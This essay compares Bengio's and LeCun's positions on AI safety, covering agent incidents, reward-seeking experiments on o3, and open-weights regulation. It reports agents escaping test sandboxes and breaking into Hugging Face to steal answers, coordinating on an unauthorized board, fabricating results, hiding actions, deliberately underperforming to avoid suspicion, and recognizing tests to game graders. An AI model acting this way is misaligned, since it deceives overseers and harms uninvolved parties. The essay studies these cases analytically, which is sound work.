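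Researchers have begun running tests of the second kind on language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. The versions with more reinforcement learning more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward, which suggests that training had made them pursue approval instead of the intended task.

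But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the result in Olmo 3, an open model. Two models are too few to show which feature of the training matters. The results still support Bengio's view that steerability is not enough, because a model can carry out instructions well while training shifts what it favors when instructions conflict.

In 2019 Bengio still hoped, like LeCun, that people could control machines through their objectives. He agreed that people have much more control over machines than over one another, since they can design and train those objectives. But he also liked Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them. The guardrail in Scientist AI is similar in spirit.

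### Premises and the designs they support

These disagreements are separate, so a person can side with LeCun on one and Bengio on another.

| Premises | Approach that follows |
|---|---|
| Designers can write adequate objectives and correct mistakes in time | LeCun's objective-driven agents |
| Agents may resist correction, and a single failure could be irreversible | Bengio's Predictor, with any agents behind a guardrail |
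| Training gives language-model agents unknown goals, but explicit objectives are trustworthy | LeCun's planner, with strict limits on today's agents |
| Instrumental goals are a real danger, but capable machines are decades away | Useful agents now, alongside long-term safety research |
| Machines will not seek power, but people will use them to seize it | Either design, with tight control over who can run it |

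Someone who fears today's agents but trusts explicit objectives would have good reason to support LeCun's research and oppose much of the current industry. LeCun nearly holds this position himself. He considers language models uncontrollable, but he has also thought them too weak to be a serious threat. That reason for not worrying becomes less convincing as the models become more capable. He gave another in October 2026, when he told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" failures of oversight and system design.

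In 2019, Bengio himself roughly held that instrumental goals were a real concern but that the relevant capabilities were still distant. He also worried that a single person might "act stupidly (more likely, greedily for their own power)" and release a dangerous system. Zador and LeCun likewise predicted in their essay that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons. An honest Predictor or an obedient robot would not protect anyone from an owner with bad intentions.

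The timetable alone does not favor either design. If human-level AI is thirty years away, as LeCun's public remarks allow, there may be time to build and test a Predictor before anyone needs a powerful agent. If it is only a few years away, Bengio has more reason to worry but less time to finish his alternative. The 2025 paper proposes "anytime preparedness", working on quick, partial protections and the full Scientist AI in parallel so that some improvement is available whenever the dangerous systems arrive.

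## How each side explains the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken rules, falsified work or escaped from test environments. LeCun blames how the companies contained and supervised the agents, while Bengio blames how the agents were trained.

### The Hugging Face breach and other cases

On July 8 OpenAI began a set of internal cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym, which launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

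OpenAI and outside investigators published separate findings on August 26, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two of the outside researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Platformer reported that the outside researchers worked for six days and produced a 91-page report. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

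METR had already published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed information, according to The Decoder. Some agents escaped from their test environments, while others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. In a case that Anthropic disclosed, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

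### LeCun's explanation

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. In his view, the agents should have been in sandboxes, which isolate a program from other systems, but OpenAI's were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism that week.

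LeCun is clearly right that the containment failed, but it is less clear that the agents did what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking, and stolen answers would have ruined the measurement. His second claim is true only if "asked" means the literal task of scoring well.

On that reading, the breach looks much like Russell's coffee robot, because an ordinary goal led to an attack on someone uninvolved. This is awkward for LeCun, whose machines would do exactly what their objectives specified. He would presumably reply that those objectives would include guardrails, so the machines wouldn't depend on a sandbox alone.

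### Bengio's explanation

In his September 11 post, Bengio argues that the agents misbehaved because imitating people and learning from rewards both give a model goals that nobody specified. After training, the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. It searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and larger models trained for longer are better at this search. He therefore expects such misbehavior to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones.

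Bengio also regards the agents' cooperation on the message board as a natural result of reward-seeking, because agents with overlapping goals can do better by communicating. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents could reach the board but not why they used it. However, sharing hints would also help with the assigned test, so using the board doesn't prove that the agents had any goal beyond a high score.

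Bengio doesn't dismiss the engineering failures. He writes that cybersecurity and corporate responsibility matter too, and that his explanation does not excuse the developers.

### What each explanation predicts

A breach requires an agent that tries to escape and a sandbox that fails to contain it. Suppose a company launches 20,000 agents, 3% of them try to escape, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one escape is then about 45%. Engineers could reduce it to about 6% either by making the sandbox ten times as hard to escape or by training the agents so that only 0.3% of them try.

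The two remedies differ in what happens when agents improve. If the next model is ten times as good at finding gaps, the chance of an escape from the better sandbox returns to 45%, and the engineers have to improve it again. BNN Bloomberg reports that Bengio fears agents able to get through cybersecurity barriers and "enter any company". LeCun's remedy can still work, but only if security improves at least as fast as the agents do.

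More escapes by more capable agents would therefore not settle the dispute, since both explanations predict them if security stays the same. Misbehavior that requires no escape is better evidence, because even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped the agents in METR's report that made up results, or a model that lowered its score to avoid suspicion. LeCun also blames poor human oversight, which could explain these cases, but overseers would then have to catch agents that hide what they did.

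The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to the trend. A company that runs ten times as many agents should expect about ten times as many incidents, even if its training and sandboxes get no worse. The public also relies on companies to disclose incidents. Platformer notes that nobody required OpenAI to release as much detail as it did about Hugging Face, and METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such cases.

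Controlled experiments can separate the causes more clearly than the incidents can, and they can help show what is wrong with today's agents. But like the incidents, they involve only language models trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't test LeCun's planner or Bengio's Predictor.

### Measuring loyalty to the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly tried to satisfy the grader, describes how the study separated these two motives.

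The researchers trained o3 further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described as fact what its grader rewarded. They could not just tell o3 this directly, because models often recognize such a statement as a test. The documents never showed an AI system responding to the information, so o3 had no behavior to copy.

The researchers made two copies of each version of o3. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leaders want single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap of 40 percentage points measures how much more the model follows the grader's preference than the leaders'. With only one copy, a shift toward double quotation marks could mean that the model had inferred that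 its users wanted them too.

Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as o3 received more reinforcement learning. The gap changed less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. This suggests that the training made o3 more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task later turned out to require the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

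| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so it already behaved much as if finishing the task was what counted. Reading that the grader valued honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. LeCun could take this as a sign that a well-chosen objective produces good behavior. But honesty that depends on the grader may disappear when the model doesn't expect to be graded, which Højmark and colleagues consider one of the main dangers.

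They checked the method on models that had been trained to pursue known goals. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward, and that version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

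This is the best evidence for Bengio's explanation because it links a change in a model's priorities to the amount of reinforcement learning, but it has important limits. The versions of o3 came from a single training run and had no safety training, so they are not the product OpenAI released. The experiments mostly covered programming, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The attempt by vigji to find the same effect in Olmo 3 failed.

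### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, using a mathematical framework for measuring training pressures. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies, such as seeking reward, that work in many environments.

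A simplified example shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1% stronger each round it succeeds. If every round uses the same task, a trick that works only on that task becomes about 21,000 times stronger, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 tasks, each task's trick gets only ten rounds and becomes about 10% stronger. The general strategy still becomes 21,000 times stronger, so it could start 1,000 times weaker than each trick and end up 19 times stronger.

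*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis based on a toy model, reached a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even when it started out very rare, provided the training was varied enough. Developers want varied training because it makes their agents useful for more kinds of work.

But the same reasoning applies to any general strategy that earns reward, including an honest attempt to do what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honesty only where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. In the example, if that happens in 1% of the rounds, reward-seeking becomes only about 10% stronger relative to honesty over the whole run. If it happens in 10% of them, reward-seeking ends up 2.7 times stronger relative to honesty. So the quality of the graders matters a great deal, and improving them is the kind of engineering LeCun has in mind.

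Experiments on training support both parts of this argument. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four environments with deliberate loopholes, including one where a model could tamper with its own reward and another where it evaluated its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. The resulting model did better on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including tests outside the areas it had trained on.

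This encouraging result shows that reinforcement learning need not make a model worse. It doesn't completely answer Bengio, because a model that has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards may also do well on tests of good behavior. Repeating the invented-documents experiment on a model trained this way would help show whether its honesty still depends on what it predicts the grader will reward.

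### Cheating and the recognition of tests

According to Højmark and colleagues, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym tests, before its release, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. If later, more capable models cheated less, that would fit LeCun's optimism better than Bengio's warning, because it would suggest that developers can reduce cheating without giving up on language models.

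But a lower rate could also come from models getting better at recognizing tests. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 recognizing that a conflict between its grader and its user was probably a test, and then siding with the user. A model that did this in a test of cheating would look more trustworthy than it was, and its written reasoning might not show that it had recognized the test. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

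Even a low cheating rate matters because companies now run so many agents. If 20,000 agents each had a chance to cheat and only 1% took it, 200 would cheat. Bengio also warned about how serious the misbehavior could become, which a cheating rate does not measure. An agent that cheats once in a hundred runs but can break into another company may do more harm than one that cheats in half its runs and can only copy an answer.

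## Open weights and regulation

Bengio and LeCun also disagree about who should be allowed to build, release and modify advanced AI. Bengio wants governments to license the most powerful systems. LeCun wants developers to publish their models' trained parameters, called open weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the models. He also wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI but not research.

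### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the two men took opposite sides on a California bill, SB 1047. According to TIME, it required companies training large models to test them rigorously for dangerous capabilities. The rules covered only models that cost $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold, according to GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"*. Developers had to give assurances against "critical harms", such as cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could sue violators.

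SB 1047 mainly regulated the developers of AI models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. Other state laws dealt mostly with the effects of AI systems. Colorado, for example, required companies to prevent high-risk systems from discriminating. LeCun, then at Meta, opposed SB 1047 because it focused on developers. He argued that regulators should deal with applications, and that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models would end open release.

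He had a point about open release. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't notice a user planning a cyberattack and close the account, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. It could give the required assurance only if the model was too weak to help much with an attack, or if its safeguards were very hard to remove.

On August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. A week later Bengio answered a critical article by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li with an essay, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). In *Why California's AI safety bill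 should (still) be signed into law*, the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that Bengio told him the law would show that innovation can continue alongside some safety precautions.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. This was close to LeCun's view, though Newsom also warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, hoped for more pragmatic rules. Because the bill never took effect, nobody found out whether it would have stopped companies from publishing their weights, as LeCun feared, or left innovation unharmed, as Bengio expected.

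### Bengio's proposals of 2026

Bengio now asks for much more than SB 1047 contained. In 2024 he reassured California's leaders that the bill did not include licensing. But in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy", report all security incidents and carry liability insurance.

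The requirement to show that a system is safe to train matters because some of the harm in 2026 came before any release, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A law covering only finished applications would not have applied, because nobody was selling or using one. At a UN event that month, Bengio said that rules on releasing models could not make AI safe by themselves, and neither could cybersecurity or monitoring. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his reasoning that a capable enough system with the wrong goal would eventually get through people's defenses, perhaps by persuading somebody to help it.

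Independent audits would be difficult. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit of an open model would also cover only the version the auditors saw. They would have to estimate what the model could do after other people had trained it further, which is harder than testing a model whose owner controls every copy.

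Liability insurance works best for harms of moderate size. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, the average cost is $500,000 a year, and an insurer could charge a little more than that. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the average cost is $1 billion a year, but no insurer could pay the claim. Insurance would therefore do little about the catastrophes that worry Bengio most. Requiring it could also discourage open release, even if the rule didn't mention open models, since a developer that gives its model away may have no income to pay the premium, and the insurer can't monitor what users do.

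On October 13, Bengio joined more than 400 scientists in a narrower request, a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests and to record failures. Companies would report every failure to the body, which would eventually make it public, according to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. LeCun would have good reason to support this, since he blames the Hugging Face breach on badly designed sandboxes, a problem that a shared standard would address.

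### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun's argument for open weights is mostly about power. In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, he predicted that people would soon receive nearly all their information through AI systems. If a few companies in the United States and China own those systems, he said, the result will be "very dangerous" for cultural and linguistic diversity, democracy and human rights. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him.

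The US government had recently blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun compared this to banning the printing press, according to Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. A country that had downloaded an open model would not have lost access to it in this way.

LeCun's alternative is Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared model without handing over their data. Each partner would train a copy on its own data and send back only the changed weights. In the simplest version, a central program averages the copies. If one partner's training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and another's moves it to 0.48, the weight in the shared model becomes 0.51. LeCun thinks a model trained this way could eventually surpass the proprietary systems.

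Tapestry depends on people who know how to train large language models, which LeCun considers uncontrollable and incapable of leading to real intelligence. His case for open release therefore rests on the assumption that language models are too weak to be very dangerous, whoever uses them, rather than on the safety of his own architecture. That assumption is harder to defend now than it was in 2024.

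On November 22, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on X of exaggerating the dangers for years "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei could stay in control. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic insists it never sought a ban. LeCun was responding to a 2023 video of Amodei telling Congress that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. That claim is true, though Amodei may well benefit from making it.

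### What publication does to each safety claim

Suppose LawZero published the weights of a perfectly honest Predictor. A fraudster could write a short program that generates 1,000 emails, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to get a bank employee to reveal a password, and sends the best. The program is the kind of goal-seeking scaffold that Bengio's safety claim does not cover. The Predictor's honesty would help the fraudster, because false estimates would lead the program to choose worse emails.

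The fraudster could also train the Predictor further and reward it whenever an email worked. This would break the rule that the effects of an answer must never influence training, so LawZero's theorem would no longer apply to the modified network, even though the original Predictor would still have no hidden goals.

LeCun's safeguard would be at least as easy to undo. He makes the intrinsic cost immutable so that the robot cannot learn to ignore it, but a person with a copy of the software could still change it. The robot with the tray, for example, went around a group of people only because its safety weight was high enough. If someone set that weight to zero, the robot would walk into the group.

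Keeping goals in a separate module makes this easier. Changing a language model's habits takes further training, whereas a user of LeCun's design would know where to find the objective. The user might still have to retrain the critic and the reflex policy, which learned from the old costs. But the world model, which is probably the most expensive part to train, would not need to change.

| | If the developer controls the system | If anyone can download it |
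|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | The guardrail checks answers and actions | A user can remove the guardrail or add a harmful scaffold |
| Objective-driven AI | The robot cannot change its intrinsic cost | A user can replace the intrinsic cost |
| Who can correct a fault | The developer, in every copy | Each user, in their own copy |

Both safety claims therefore depend on who controls the finished system. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this, writing that access to Scientist AI would have to be restricted. LeCun's preference for regulating applications also fits his design fairly well. A world model without a cost module has no goals, so a regulator could reasonably wait to inspect any robot built from it, but a person who wants to build a dangerous robot will not submit it for inspection.

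Bengio's rules would be hard for LawZero to meet too. He told the Security Council that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. A powerful Predictor could cause such harm in the wrong hands, so LawZero could meet this standard only if experts judged the Predictor together with its guardrail and access controls. The theorem alone wouldn't satisfy the experts, because it depends on two numbers that nobody can measure.

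### Reasons to publish anyway

The risk depends on the number of bad actors as well as what each could do. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and one in 10,000 of them wants to use it for a serious attack, which makes ten potential attackers. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers and blocked nine of them, one would remain. It could also have improved its blocking after the first attack, or withdrawn the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments still have some ways to reduce the risk once developers have lost control, but only if they apply export controls at the right points.

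However, the United States used the same power to withdraw models in June, against foreign users of Anthropic's models. A hospital that depends on a foreign company's AI could lose it because of a trade dispute unrelated to safety. Open weights protect the hospital from this because a model can't be recalled once its weights are released, even if it is dangerous.

Open models also help safety research, including research on Bengio's claims. An independent researcher needed Olmo 3's public weights to check whether it, like o3, prioritized satisfying its grader. Outsiders could have tested o3 itself only if OpenAI had given them access.

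Many of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Predictor, such as searching for dangerous Predictors with a similar loss, also require its weights. LawZero could let a few auditors access the weights under supervision, which would avoid most of the risk of publishing them, but then few people would be examining the model. Three outside researchers had six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach, while anybody with enough computing power can study an open model for as long as they like.

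Competition is another reason to publish weights. If customers can run a good free model on their own machines, companies with closed models can't charge as much or impose whatever terms they want. The free model doesn't have to be the very best one, so much of this benefit would remain if developers delayed publication briefly.

### What a short lead is worth

The effectiveness of restricting open weights would depend partly on how far open models trail closed ones. For example, the best closed models might be American, and the best open model might be Chinese and three months behind them.

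National restrictions would then achieve little. A US law against publishing powerful weights would stop American developers but not the Chinese developer. A rule that covered only closed American models could even put open models ahead. If a safety review delayed every closed release by four months and open models kept improving at the same rate, the best open model would go from three months behind to one month ahead. For this reason, the international agreement Bengio calls for makes more sense than a national law, but it needs China's cooperation and could easily take longer than three months to reach.

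But a gap of a few months can still be valuable, especially in cybersecurity, where companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. About 35% of the flaws would remain after three months, and about 13% after six. Restrictions that lengthened the gap would therefore reduce the damage if defenders used the extra time to fix flaws.

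This would help less with dangers that nobody can patch. If an open model could help someone design a dangerous virus, a few months would not be enough to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. So the strongest case for restricting open weights concerns a few abilities that are slow to defend against, and does not extend to every model near the frontier. A gap measured on general benchmarks would not show how far open models are from those abilities.

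### What the two organizations will release

Neither LawZero nor AMI Labs appears to have publicly committed to publishing or withholding the weights of its main models. LawZero's technical work points toward withholding its weights, because the limits it suggests on what a public version may answer would be useless if anyone could download the weights.

LeCun's public statements point toward openness, but they mostly concern shared language models. Even for Tapestry, he said partners would exchange parameters "as open as possible", which leaves room for exceptions. AMI builds world models for industry, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, and its investors expect a return on more than a billion dollars. It could publish its research and still sell access to its best models.

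### Risk, power and money

Bengio's case for requiring proof of safety before training rests largely on the risk that advanced AI could escape human control. If somebody proved that it never could, he would still have reasons to worry about terrorists and about concentrated power, which he listed at the Security Council alongside loss of control. LeCun could hardly keep recommending that everyone publish their weights if he became convinced that open models would let small groups kill millions of people, but he would still object to leaving the technology with a few companies.

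| Position | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Bengio: developers must prove safety before training | A high estimate of the risk |
| Bengio: international institutions should govern AI | Risk that crosses borders, and fear of concentrated power |
| LeCun: governments should not regulate research | A low estimate of the risk |
| LeCun: developers should publish their weights | Fear of concentrated power, and a low estimate of the risk |

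Bengio and LeCun agree about power more than their quarrel suggests. In November 2025 Bengio co-wrote a proposal for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. It warned that countries without their own leading models or the hardware to train them would have to choose "between dependence and weakness", according to Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). LeCun has a similar goal for Tapestry. Bengio would share control among governments and institutions, while LeCun would give it to anyone with a copy of the model. Which approach one prefers depends largely on whether one is more afraid of governments misusing their control or of individuals whom nobody controls.

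Commercial interest is harder to rule out as a reason for LeCun's position. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when he opposed SB 1047, so the bill threatened his employer's strategy. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had signed the letter with Bengio, accused "powerful tech interests" of trying to kill the bill while claiming to support safety. LeCun has since left Meta and still defends open weights as firmly as before, which suggests that he believes what he says. It is harder to tell whether his opposition to regulating research is sincere, because his new company, AMI, would benefit from light regulation as Meta did.

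Bengio has interests too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders. It does depend on governments, though, and he mentions a plan to raise billions more. Strict safety rules would also create demand for the guardrails that LawZero is developing. But he supported SB 1047 ten months before he launched LawZero, so the organization can't explain his original position. In the same essay, he admits to an earlier bias in the other direction, when for years he played down the risks of AI because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

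A decision that requires a sacrifice would be better evidence than a speech. For example, AMI could publish the weights of a world model that its competitors would pay for, and LawZero could submit its Predictor to independent experts who were free to conclude that it was unsafe to deploy.
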